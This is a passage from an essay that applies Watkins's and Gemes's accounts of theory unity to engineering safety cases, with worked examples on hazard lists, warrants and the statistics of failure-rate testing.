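Gemes can also answer the charge that his definition is ad hoc, since he developed content parts for other problems before applying them to Watkins. He was still presenting the definition to logicians in 2007, in a mailing-list message, *A Query about Logical Content*. A related message, *Why Do we Need a New Notion of Logical Content*, discusses Popper's idea that one statement is closer to the truth than another if its true consequences include all of the other's and more. By that standard, "Sydney has a harbour bridge" is no closer to the truth than its denial, because the denial implies "Sydney has no harbour bridge or Paris has a tower", which is true but does not follow from the correct statement. If only content parts count, this consequence is excluded because it is not a content part of the denial.

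The other four rules are still needed. Gemes's earlier definition of a natural axiomatization had no decomposition rule, so it lets an author combine the laws about ravens and salt into one axiom. The resulting theory has only one part, so the whole can't be compared with separate parts. He therefore prefers Watkins's rules, with the fourth replaced, for explaining organic fertility.

### Unity in the world

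Oddie instead reworked Watkins's account of unity in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and combined this with a thoroughgoing realism about causation, law and theory. He reports that the new account appears to satisfy most of what Watkins wanted from a concept of unity. It also implies that a unified theory must be deep, a result Oddie had not been looking for. Depth was another virtue that Watkins had argued for at length.

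An approach of this kind removes the rewriting problem. In a theory that also says all ravens are black, "If all ravens are black, then salt dissolves in water" can replace the plain claim about salt without changing which possible worlds fit the theory. If unity depends on causes and laws in those worlds, the new wording can't create unity. The tick theory describes a causal route from bite to microbe to rash, and that route exists however many axioms someone uses to describe it. Maxwell's objection to looking for unity in the axioms supports the same view.

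The disadvantage of Oddie's account is that a reader has to know what causes what before judging whether a theory is unified. To apply Watkins's rules, the reader only has to know what follows from what and which terms are theoretical. Someone who doubts that causes and laws exist over and above regularities can't use Oddie's account.

### Who chooses the basic words?

The content requirement defeats every rewriting described so far, but only within a fixed language, because atomic sentences are atomic only relative to a choice of basic words. Suppose someone invents the word "bridgy" and calls Sydney bridgy if and only if these two statements are both true or both false: that Sydney has a harbour bridge, and that the nothing nothings. In a language with "bridgy" as a basic word and no basic word for having a harbour bridge, the old theory becomes:

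1. The nothing nothings.
2. Sydney is bridgy.

Both axioms are atomic sentences, so both are content parts, and they also satisfy all the other rules. Together they imply that Sydney has a harbour bridge, which neither implies alone, so the list passes again.

A natural defence is to require that every property people can observe directly have its own basic word. "Has a harbour bridge" then goes back into the language, the claim about the bridge becomes a separate axiom, and the list fails, as it should. This is a modest addition to Watkins's rules, which already distinguish theoretical terms from others.

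It doesn't settle the choice of theoretical words, however. Keep "bite" and "rash" as they are, but replace "carries the microbe" with "matched", where a person is matched if she has both a bite and the microbe, or neither. The tick theory can now be stated in three axioms:

1. Everyone with a bite is matched.
2. Everyone who is not matched gets a rash.
3. Everyone with a bite gets a rash.

These three axioms are equivalent to the original pair. For example, they imply that every carrier gets a rash. A carrier with a bite gets the rash by the third axiom, while a carrier without a bite is not matched and so gets it by the second. The three axioms are independent, and each is a content part in the new language. But the third is now the theory's entire testable content, so adding the other two yields no new predictions. The theory that served as the simplest example of organic fertility therefore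 fails on both readings, although its implications and what doctors can observe are unchanged.

Almost anyone would say that "carries the microbe" is the better basic term, because a microbe is a thing in the blood whether or not a tick has bitten the person, while being matched is only a comparison between two facts about her. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the world contains, and it doesn't follow from any of the five rules, even after their repair. So Gemes's logical repair relies on a little of the realism that Oddie adopted openly. Once people have agreed on the basic terms, rewording the axioms no longer lets a list like the one about ravens and salt pass. Anyone who applies the requirement to a safety case has to settle those terms first.

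## What happens when the requirement is applied to a safety case?

Nobody seems to have published work applying Watkins's requirement to safety cases, so the translation and worked cases below are new and have not been peer reviewed. But some safety engineers already treat the argument of a safety case as a proof, and their work settles much of the translation.

### From claims to axioms

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe a strict method of writing safety cases, in which a finished argument should read as an informal proof. They treat the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, as its premises. They call the steps between claims "axioms", meaning statements that certain claims together imply another.

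For Watkins's purposes, the axioms of a safety case are its lowest supporting claims, its assumptions and its warrants. The top claim and the claims in the middle of the argument are consequences, because they follow from the claims beneath them. Counting them as axioms would break the independence rule.

Evidence is not part of the theory. A report of last month's valve tests is a reason to believe a claim about the valve, but it is not a claim about how the valve will behave. Some authors mix the two by resting a claim on both evidence and other claims. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) separates them by inserting a new claim directly above the evidence, so that every step rests either on claims alone or on evidence alone.

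Completeness claims don't need a category of their own. In Assurance 2.0, the claim that a list covers everything is a "side-claim": if it is true, the other claims imply the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is equivalent to treating it as one more supporting claim:

side-claim → (other claims → claim above) ⇔ (side-claim and other claims) → claim above

The basic terms still have to be chosen. For the pressure vessel, they can describe things a technician could record, such as whether a signal was sent and whether the valve closed in time. A technician could not record "acceptably safe" in this way, so that term needs an observable stand-in, such as "the pressure stays below the limit" or "the vessel does not burst this year". If the safety case's author rejects every stand-in, no observation could count against the top claim.

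A set of claims can meet the requirement even if their joint consequences have nothing to do with safety. For example, "everyone on the site holds a pass" and "everyone who holds a pass has sat an exam" meet it because together they imply that everyone on the site has sat an exam, which neither implies alone. But that conclusion does not show that the vessel is safe.

### The linked claims pass

We can write the first engineer's three claims as generalisations about occasions, where an occasion is any moment in the vessel's working life plus the minute after it.

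1. The sensor claim: whenever the pressure passes the set point, a signal goes out at that moment.
2. The valve claim: whenever a signal goes out, the valve closes within two seconds.
3. The pressure claim: whenever the valve closes within two seconds of the start of an occasion, the pressure stays below the limit for the rest of the minute.

Together, the three claims predict that if the pressure passes the set point on a particular occasion, it will stay below the limit for the next minute. There are three ways to divide the claims into two groups, each separating one claim from the other two. After a division, the prediction still follows from one of the groups only if that group rules out every occasion on which the pressure passes the set point and then, within a minute, the limit. For each group, the table gives an occasion of this kind that the group allows.

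| Claim on its own | What could happen if only that claim were true | What could happen if only the other two were true |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor claim | The signal goes out but the valve stays open | No signal goes out and the valve stays open |
| Valve claim | No signal goes out | The signal goes out but the valve stays open |
| Pressure claim | The valve stays open | The signal goes out and the valve closes in time, but the pressure still passes the limit |

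Every division loses the prediction, so the claims pass on the strong reading.

The three claims also pass Gemes's test, under which a claim is a real part of a theory only if the whole theory allows everything the claim allows, described in the claim's own terms. For example, the sensor claim allows a signal without excess pressure, which happens when a technician sends one by hand. The whole theory allows this too, provided that the valve then closes and the pressure stays below the limit. The other two claims pass in the same way. The structure is the same as in the tick example, with one more link, but here observers can check every link.

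### One stray claim

A fourth claim might be that the staff are certified. This is testable, since it predicts that each member of staff will have a certificate, but none of the other claims mentions staff or certificates. So the four claims together fail on the strong reading and pass on the weak one. Adding a claim about ravens to the tick theory had the same result.

Neither verdict helps an inspector much. On the weak reading, stray claims make no difference. On the strong reading, one stray claim among a hundred linked ones makes the whole set fail, and nearly all real safety cases would fail because they contain so many training records and review reports. The division that caused the failure is more informative than the verdict because it identifies a claim with no stated connection to the others. The inspector can then ask the author how the certificates relate to the pressure.

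The author might answer by adding another claim, the warrant "If the staff are certified, the valve closes within two seconds of a signal." This seems to supply the missing connection.

### A bare warrant

The simplest way to see what such a warrant achieves is to take two claims from the second engineer's safety case and connect them to the conclusion:

1. The staff are certified.
2. The steel meets its standard.
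3. If the staff are certified and the steel meets its standard, the vessel will not burst this year.

Together, these three claims imply that the vessel will not burst this year. The prediction needs all three, because any two leave a burst possible, so the set passes on the strong reading. But it would also pass if the first two claims were that the control room is blue and that the manager plays chess, provided the author changed the warrant to match.

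Gemes's test removes this loophole, as it did in the harbour bridge example. The warrant alone allows the staff to be uncertified and the vessel to burst, which the three statements together exclude, so it is not a content part of the theory. The natural axioms are these:

1. The staff are certified.
2. The steel meets its standard.
3. The vessel will not burst this year.

No prediction needs more than one of these, so the set is a list and fails even on the weak reading.

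This result seems right. Someone who already accepts the claims about staff and steel can accept the warrant only by also accepting that the vessel will not burst, and the warrant gives no reason to believe that.

A more general warrant can meet the requirement. Suppose the safety case claims that everyone who services the valve is certified, and that everyone who is certified can set a valve to close within two seconds. Together these imply that everyone who services the valve can set it to close within two seconds. Both claims are content parts, as in the tick example, so the pair passes. The claim about certified people also covers people who have never been near this vessel, so an inspector who doubts it could test it on certified technicians at another plant.

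The bare warrant matters because authors can always write one. Rushby considers a step in which some claims merely suggest a conclusion:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

He argues that such a step must be missing some claim, a, that would turn "suggest" into "imply". If nobody can think of a suitable a, the step is a fallacy. But the weakest claim that works is "if p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ, then c", which is a bare warrant. An author can therefore make any step deductive without learning anything new about the system, so requiring every step to be deductive does not by itself rule out a safety case that is a list of separate claims.

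Rushby would not accept a bare warrant either, but his safeguard is to require a written justification for each step. Reviewers examine it before they agree that the lower claims really imply the claim above. A reviewer can use Gemes's test to show that a warrant adds nothing to the conclusion, but not to judge whether the justification behind the warrant is any good.

### A list of hazards and a claim that it is complete

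Engineers often argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each of its hazards. Suppose the hazard list for the vessel has three entries: a cracked weld, a worn seal and a fuel tank that stands too close. The safety case then makes two claims:

1. Every hazard is on the list.
2. The engineers have eliminated everything on the list.

It follows that the engineers have eliminated every hazard. This argument looks just like the tick example, with "hazard", "on the list" and "eliminated" in place of "bite", "microbe" and "rash".

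The difference is that the safety case also states what is on the list. The worn seal is on the list, so the second claim alone implies that the engineers have eliminated it. The railway line behind the plant is not on the list, so the first claim alone implies that it is not a hazard. No prediction about a particular thing needs both claims. "The engineers have eliminated every hazard" needs both only because it combines all these separate results, as "all ravens are black and salt dissolves in water" combines two.

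Gemes's formal test gives the same result. The second claim, taken alone, allows the worn seal to be off the list and still present. The full safety case rules this out because it lists the seal, so the claim is not a content part. The natural axioms are instead that the list has these three entries, that the engineers have eliminated the weld crack, that they have eliminated the worn seal, that they have moved the fuel tank, and that nothing else is a hazard.

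The prediction that the vessel will not burst is one more item on the list, although the author might reply that it needs every claim. To derive it, the safety case needs the further claim that the vessel will burst only if some hazard remains. Since the case also implies that no hazard remains, this warrant, like the previous one, reduces to the prediction it was meant to support.

This is a good way to argue, which might suggest that the test is wrong. Someone who searches every room of a house, and confirms on the plans that it has no other rooms, has an excellent reason to believe that the house is empty. Critics had said that an argument from a list of hazards could never be deductive, because nobody can know that the list is complete. Rushby replies that the author should add the claim that these are the only hazards. "This is not a trick", he writes, because doubts will then focus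 on the evidence for that claim, such as the method of hazard analysis, how carefully the engineers applied it and how well it has worked before.

The test also removes the links an inspector needs to see which conclusions a new fault puts in doubt. Suppose the weld cracks again. In the original argument, the conclusion that the vessel will not burst depends on the elimination of every hazard, so it loses its support. In the natural version, "the vessel will not burst" is a separate axiom, and nothing in the set indicates that a cracked weld is a reason to doubt it.

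Gemes's test works for what a set of claims asserts, but it does not show which claims are reasons for which others. A safety case can be a list in Watkins's sense and still be a good argument. The test does show that the hazards in this case have nothing in common except their place on the list, and that the case doesn't explain how any of them could burst the vessel. The argument depends almost entirely on the completeness claim, a single sentence that rules out every hazard not on the list. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, suspected that engineers would find it much harder to justify the claim that they had identified every hazard than to justify the accuracy of what they already know.

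### Hazards as kinds of event

An author can often turn such an argument into an integrated one by describing kinds of event instead of naming hazards one by one. Consider these claims:

1. Whenever the pressure passes the set point, the cause is a surge in the supply or a fire.
2. Whenever the supply surges, the pressure stays below the limit.
3. Whenever there is a fire, the pressure stays below the limit.

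Together the three claims predict that whenever the pressure passes the set point, it stays below the limit. Without the completeness claim, a blocked outlet might raise the pressure, which the other two claims would not cover. Without the claim about surges, a surge might take the pressure past the limit, and without the claim about fires, a fire might. The prediction therefore no longer follows under any of the three divisions.

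All three claims are also content parts. For example, the completeness claim allows a fire that doesn't raise the pressure to the set point, and so does the whole set. The safety case no longer states which fires and surges will happen, so the claims don't break up into separate facts about named things. The claims meet the requirement on its strong reading, and the completeness claim contributes to the prediction as much as the other two.

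The rewritten version also brings out a requirement that is easy to miss when hazards are listed and checked one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby want the side-claim to establish that the argument covers hazards in combination as well as individually. If the engineers have studied surges without fires and fires without surges, they can claim only that the pressure stays below the limit when exactly one of these happens. The completeness claim may still be true, but the prediction no longer follows, because a fire and a surge together could take the pressure past the limit.

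### Adding up the risks

Engineers can rarely eliminate a hazard altogether, and usually claim only that it is unlikely to cause an accident. Suppose three hazards have at most these chances of bursting the vessel in any year:

- a surge in the supply: 1 in 10,000
- a fire: 2 in 10,000
- a faulty weld: 0.5 in 10,000

If every burst comes from at least one of these, the total chance of a burst is at most

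1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 in 10,000 a year.

The hazards don't have to be independent. If a fire and a surge sometimes cause a burst together, the sum counts that burst twice, so the true total is lower than the sum.

The limit of 3.5 depends on all four claims. Without the figure for fires, the safety case would not rule out fires bursting the vessel every year, and without the completeness claim, it would not rule out an unlisted cause doing so. If the claims are divided into two groups, neither group is enough to establish the limit, so the set meets the requirement on the strong reading.

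An author can't turn these claims into a list without losing information. For example, suppose the author keeps the three figures but replaces the completeness claim with "the total is at most 3.5 in 10,000". If the engineers then discover that surges can never burst the vessel, the limit falls to 2.5 in 10,000 under the original claims but stays at 3.5 in 10,000 under the new ones, because nothing in them connects the total to its causes.

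This did not happen with the eliminated hazards, because that safety case ruled out all bursts and so left nothing for a claim about their causes to cover. Here bursts remain possible, so it matters what would cause them. Gemes defined content parts for statements that are true or false, not for quantities, so this example borrows his idea without strictly applying his definition.

Rushby's 2017 paper contains a calculation with the same feature. If a system can fail only when it has a fault, the chance that it fails when called upon is

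P(fails) = P(fails if faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free)).

Rushby writes that early nuclear regulators seem to have presumed that a protection system was faulty, so they relied on extensive testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted a 90 per cent probability that the system had no faults, they would have needed much less testing, just enough to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands. The claim about faults limits the chance of failure to 1 in 10 and the claim about testing limits it to 1 in 100, so together they limit it to 1 in 1,000. Rushby warns that he is simplifying, since the 90 per cent is a degree of confidence, and a full treatment would have to show that the two estimates can be made separately.

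### Is a safety case enough like a theory?

Watkins wrote about scientific theories, which followers of Popper regard as conjectures. Scientists in that tradition value bold claims because bold claims predict more. An operator writes a safety case to justify a decision, and so would rather make modest claims that are likely to be true.

Claims can be weakened only so far, though. "The valve closes within ten seconds" is less likely to be false than "the valve closes within two seconds", but it can't be combined with the claim that closing the valve within two seconds keeps the pressure below the limit to show that the pressure stays there. The claims in a safety case must together be strong enough to imply its top claim, and the requirement makes any shortfall visible.

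Sandom (2011), in *Safety Assurance*, argues that a safety claim should count as a tentative hypothesis until people have tried hard to prove it false. Otherwise, he warns, it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers who start from the claim that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports it. Peter Bishop of Adelard wrote in 2014 that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation takes a similar approach. It requires confidence-building measures, independent of the supplier, that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable.

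Scientists and engineers still respond differently to a failed prediction. If a planet is not where their theory predicts, astronomers have to change the theory or question the observation, whereas an engineer whose valve takes three seconds to close can replace the valve and keep the claim. More fundamentally, Popper denied that passing tests could justify a theory, while Bloomfield and Rushby want a justification so thorough that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. But organic fertility depends only on what the claims imply, so someone can apply the requirement without taking a side in that disagreement.

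A more serious obstacle is that many safety arguments are inductive. The supporting claims only make the top claim likely, so the top claim doesn't follow from them, and they may have no joint consequence.

Rushby answers by separating two kinds of doubt. Logic doubt concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemic doubt concerns whether people know enough about the system and its surroundings for the premises to be credible. He illustrates the difference with a computer-checked proof of the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, so a sceptical reader will examine its premises and what its conclusion means. He proposes that software should check the logic of safety cases so that human reviewers can concentrate on epistemic doubt.

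Assurance 2.0 follows the same division and asks for deductive steps wherever possible. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every inductive step contains an unnamed doubt, which the author should remove or state. Rushby adds that safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp all at once, so reviewers need to check them one step at a time, which they can do if each step is deductive. An inductive step has a gap, and if the author believes that something elsewhere in the case fills it, the reviewer can't judge that step on its own.

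A safety case is still not certain, because Bloomfield and Rushby regard the premises as reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion can be no stronger than its premises. Rushby also allows inductive steps in drafts, since people discover missing claims gradually. In the finished case, the remaining doubt is about the evidence, which is outside the theory in the translation used here. Watkins's requirement therefore suits a safety case written in this style.

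The requirement suits inductive arguments less well, because whoever applies it must first supply the missing claims, and the result depends on which claims they choose. The argument about certificates and steel is a list if they add only a bare warrant, but part of it becomes integrated if they add general claims about what certified people can do. Nobody can tell from the requirement which version the original author had in mind.

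The last difference is that a safety case is about one system. This causes no problem for the three linked claims about the vessel, because they apply to every occasion when the pressure rises. But many safety cases also state particular facts, which do cause problems.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from a tutorial by the safety researcher Michael Holloway. A teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for an argument that Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four supporting claims: Tim has met the legal requirements for driving, he has not had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life right now might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important considerations and whether they are sufficient. They would rather have specialists develop a separate theory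 of driving safety among young men, which the argument could cite.

Suppose the theory is that any young man with these four characteristics drives safely. This is much better than a bare warrant, because accident records for other drivers could refute it. But it still fails Gemes's test when combined with the four facts about Tim. The theory alone is consistent with Tim having a bad reputation and driving badly, which the full argument excludes. The natural axioms are the four facts, the statement that Tim drives safely, and the theory restricted to young men other than Tim.

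The same thing would happen in physics if someone counted the present position of the Moon as an axiom of Newton's theory. Physicists avoid the problem by treating such facts as initial conditions rather than part of the theory, and Watkins's conditional predictions also leave them out. The obvious remedy is to treat the particular facts in a safety case the same way and apply the requirement only to its general claims. The bare warrant about certificates and steel would still fail, because there is no other general claim to combine it with.

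It does change what the requirement can reveal about Tim. Without the four facts, the argument contains only one general claim, so there are no separate parts to compare with the whole. Any integration is in the specialists' theory. Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately keep such theories out of the argument, because arguments that include them become too long to follow. Someone who applies the requirement only to the diagram of a safety case may therefore call the case a list, even though the connections are in a theory that the diagram cites.

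## Which claims in a safety case can be tested?

Watkins's requirement compares the testable consequences of a set of claims with those of its parts, so whether a set meets the requirement depends on what counts as testable. So far, we have counted a claim as testable if some observation could refute it. By that standard, "the staff are certified" is as testable as "the valve closes within two seconds of a signal", even though we would learn nothing about what the vessel will do from finding a certificate missing.

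People check safety cases in three different ways. An engineer who sends a signal and times the valve is testing the system. An auditor who asks to see the signed report of a software review is checking a record. A reviewer who asks whether the claims about the sensor and the valve imply that the pressure stays below the limit is assessing the argument. A safety case can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the sensor takes ten seconds to respond, for example, the valve can pass every test and every record can be in order, while the argument still fails to show that the pressure stays below the limit. The argument can also fail while the system works. *Critical rationalism and engineering* (Staples, 2014) points out that manufacturers sometimes recall a product that has served all its users well, because new evidence has undermined the reason for thinking it safe.

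### Behaviour under stated conditions

The easiest claims to test concern what a system does in given circumstances. Staples writes them in the form

[E(x, a); D(a)] ⊢ R(x, a)

which means that in any state of the world x, if the environmental conditions E hold and the artefact a fits the design D, then a meets the requirement R. For the valve, E might be that the temperature is between −10 and 40 °C and a signal arrives, D that the valve is of the specified make and correctly fitted, and R that it closes within two seconds. A valve that takes three seconds on a mild day counts against the claim, unless somebody built or fitted it wrongly. In that case the valve is at fault and the claim survives.

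That exception is reasonable but easy to abuse. After any failure, an author can protect the claim by adding that it was never meant to apply in those circumstances, which philosophers call ad hoc rescue. Staples allows engineers more freedom here than scientists, because an engineering theory doesn't have to be general. But if the vessel case excludes frosty days from the valve claim, another part of the case has to cover them.

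A claim is easiest to rescue from contrary evidence when its original conditions were vague, as in "under normal operation". The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks authors to make their claims explicit, on the grounds that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

### Failure probabilities

Valves sometimes stick, so safety cases usually claim a limit on how often a part fails instead of claiming that it never does. No series of trials can strictly contradict such a limit. If a valve fails at most once in 500 demands on average, it could still fail three times in the first 100, though the chance of three or more failures is at most about 1 in 900. People who rely on such claims have to agree how improbable a result must be before they treat it as a refutation, and they commonly choose 5 per cent.

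Some results would refute a claim by any sensible standard. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe Boeing's safety assessment for the 787 airliner, which put the likelihood of a battery cell venting smoke at less than one in 10 billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. If the assessment had been right, the chance of two failures in that time would have been less than 1 in 70 billion.

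Supporting a limit takes more work than refuting one. Suppose the pressure vessel's safety case says that the sensor fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, the logic (the circuit that turns the sensor's reading into a signal) on 1 in 10,000, and the valve on 1 in 500. The chain fails only if at least one part does, so its chance of failure is at most

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0031

whether or not the parts fail independently.

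Engineers could test this by raising the pressure past the set point again and again. If the chance of failure is p on every trial, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers need enough trials that a chain worse than the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0031, this is 2.9957 / 0.0031048, or 964.9, so they need 965 trials without a failure. When p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p. The same formula applies to each part.

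| What the engineers test | Claimed limit per demand | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 0.0031 | 965 |
| Sensor | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Logic | 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| Valve | 0.002 | 1,497 |

A test with "95 per cent confidence" would rarely pass a chain worse than the limit. That does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this chain is within the limit.

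The separate tests need 34,448 trials between them, about 36 times as many as the end-to-end test, because each part has a tighter limit than the whole. They also put a tighter limit on the whole chain's failure rate. A chain that fails too often would be most likely to pass all three tests if every failure came from the valve, which gets the fewest trials, and even then 1,497 trials without a failure would limit the failure rate to 0.002. This assumes the chain has no faults except those of its parts. If the sensor's test only shows that a signal eventually comes, and the valve's test starts when the signal arrives, neither test would detect a slow sensor, but an end-to-end trial would.

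In the tick example, observers could check only the joint consequence of the two axioms. Here they can also test each claim separately, but testing the joint consequence takes far less work. That test can't replace the others, because the chain might pass with a sensor twice as bad as claimed if the valve were better than claimed. An engineer who moved that sensor to another plant would then be relying on an unchecked figure.

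The test also fails many good systems. A chain at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A single failed trial doesn't refute the claim, however, because a chain at the limit should fail about three of the 965 trials. At the 5 per cent standard, zero failures support the claim, seven or more count against it, and one to six leave the matter open.

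All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chances of the next, and representative of real demands. An engineer who opens and closes a valve 965 times in an afternoon keeps it warm and loose, but a valve on a working vessel may sit still for months and then stick. The batteries on the 787 illustrate the danger of unrepresentative tests. Their maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that the damage would not spread to other cells. But it tested a development unit, below the battery's maximum operating temperature, in a setup that did not fully match the installation on the aircraft.

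### Failures too rare to test for

Testing requires about 3/p trials, so it becomes impractical when p is very small. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers who ran one copy continuously should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

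Programmers correct faults as they find them, but testing a program until its predicted failure rate is low enough can take too long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 corrections, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli found that showing that separately written versions of a program fail independently would also take too long.

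Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise held that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate it than because nobody can achieve it. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Sandom, citing their paper, says that demonstrating even this much weaker requirement would take more than ten years of continuous operation with no dangerous failures and no modifications.

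A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves about a much longer future. Suppose somebody begins by treating all failure rates λ as equally likely and then watches a system run for t hours without failing. Her revised probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging over all rates gives

∫ t·e^(−2λt) dλ = 1/2

So after a year without failure, she should give even odds on a second year.

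Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles people drove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet could cover it sooner, but the public would then be part of the test.

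The limits are less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. They warn that this speedup is hardly ever available for real-time software such as flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. It helps more with an emergency shutdown program, provided the testers can simulate realistic emergencies that quickly.

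Engineers can also use evidence other than testing, as in Rushby's calculation, where 90 per cent confidence that a system had no faults did part of the work. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think that expert judgement will inevitably keep a role because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. But doubt is expensive. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and can say nothing about the remaining 1 per cent. On the most pessimistic assumption, the system always fails in that remaining case, so the chance of failure is

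0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

or about 1 in 91. To support a figure of one in a billion this way, the expert's doubt would itself have to be below one in a billion.

Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. That goes a little too far, because such claims can be refuted, as Boeing's claim was. But if no practical test could support a figure, a safety case shouldn't present that figure as a test result.

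### "Nothing else" and "it cannot"

"We have identified every hazard" and "the system cannot do X" are both claims that something does not exist. One unforeseen hazard refutes the first, and one success at X refutes the second. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't establish either claim unless the search covered every possibility.

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. Its last defence was a blowout preventer, which seals a well by cutting through the pipe. Rae and Alexander report that the preventer's control system alone had a 472-page risk assessment. Investigators later found that the preventer had failed because the pipe had buckled and become hard to cut, a possibility nobody had considered. Rae and Alexander also cite an estimate that about a fifth of accidents involve a hazard that analysts missed but could reasonably have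 been expected to find.

People can sometimes refute a completeness claim before an accident happens. Sandom recalls that the sociologist Charles Perrow had described how a storm could cut a nuclear plant's power supply and also disable its emergency generators, much as happened at Fukushima. A reader who compares such a scenario with a hazard list may quickly find a hazard that the list omits.

Completeness claims are easier to test if they describe kinds of event. For example, the claim "Whenever the pressure passes the set point, the cause is a surge or a fire" can be tested each time the pressure passes that point. If an operator traces one of these rises to a blocked outlet, the claim is false, even if the valve closed and nothing burst. A long record of rises caused only by surges or fires supports the claim. By the same formula as before, 965 such rises would limit other causes to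 0.31 per cent of the total, as long as future rises resemble past ones.

The formula doesn't work for claims that something can't be done when an opponent may try to do it. Suppose the safety case claims that no outsider can open the valve by remote control, and hired testers fail in 965 attempts. Their attempts are not a random sample of what a saboteur will try, since a saboteur looks for a method that works. AI developers face a similar problem when they argue that a model cannot perform a dangerous task.

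An author can make a claim that someone cannot do something more testable by limiting it. "Four specialists with full drawings and two weeks will not get in" is a prediction that an exercise can refute, though success against one team doesn't guarantee success against a better one. The author can also derive the claim from something people can inspect. If the valve has no connection to any outside network, nobody can open it over one. If the supply bottle holds too little gas to bring the vessel to its limit, no sequence of commands will burst the vessel by overfilling it. These claims depend on the wiring and the bottle, which a technician can check.

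### Claims about what is necessary

Security specialists often justify a measure by claiming that a system is insecure without it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could refute this claim, because refuting it would require finding a system that lacks the measure and is secure. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, since an attack may still come. Herley had used a six-character password at an online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a critic could reply that nobody had guessed it yet.

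A single failure can refute a claim that a measure is enough. For example, one successful guess would refute the claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe against guessing.

Even the modest claim that a measure improves security is hard to test. If people with and without the measure fare equally well, its supporters can say that the kind of attack it guards against hasn't happened. Herley compares this to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. He proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, one could compare survival rates in sinkings with and without them.

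Without such conditions, Herley warns, people can always find reasons to add measures but never to remove them. The measures may then become impossible to follow. Someone who followed the advice to use a different password for each of 100 accounts might have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests a more optimistic view of progress in the field, in which security claims develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories did and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did.

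Testing by attack works well for claims that a set of measures is enough, because each successful attack is a counterexample. It doesn't answer Herley's objection, since no attack can show that a measure was unnecessary.

Safety engineers have better replies. They usually state risks per year, and a claim that a safeguard is necessary can be refuted if it has a deadline. For example, a single vessel that lasts a year without a cut-off valve refutes the claim that any such vessel will burst within a year. Engineers can also disable a safeguard on purpose. They can hold the valve open on a test vessel, create a surge and check whether the pressure reaches the limit. If the pressure levels off below the limit, the vessel didn't need the valve for a surge of that size. The result also applies to other vessels of the same design, because fires and surges don't adapt to defences. Herley's argument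 still mostly holds for sabotage, since saboteurs can change their methods in response to the defences.

The argument also does little to weaken the main structure of a safety case, where the supporting claims are meant to be enough for the top claim. It is more of a problem for lists of requirements, which imply that every item is needed. In the linked version of the vessel case, a reader can see which conclusion would no longer follow without the valve claim, which a bare list doesn't show. But this shows only that the case as written needs the valve claim, and another argument might reach the same conclusion without it.

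### Records, and checks that could not fail

"The software was reviewed" is a claim about a process, and an auditor could refute it by finding that no review took place. But we can't use it to predict anything about the software, because a careless review of bad software leaves the same kind of record as a careful review of good software.

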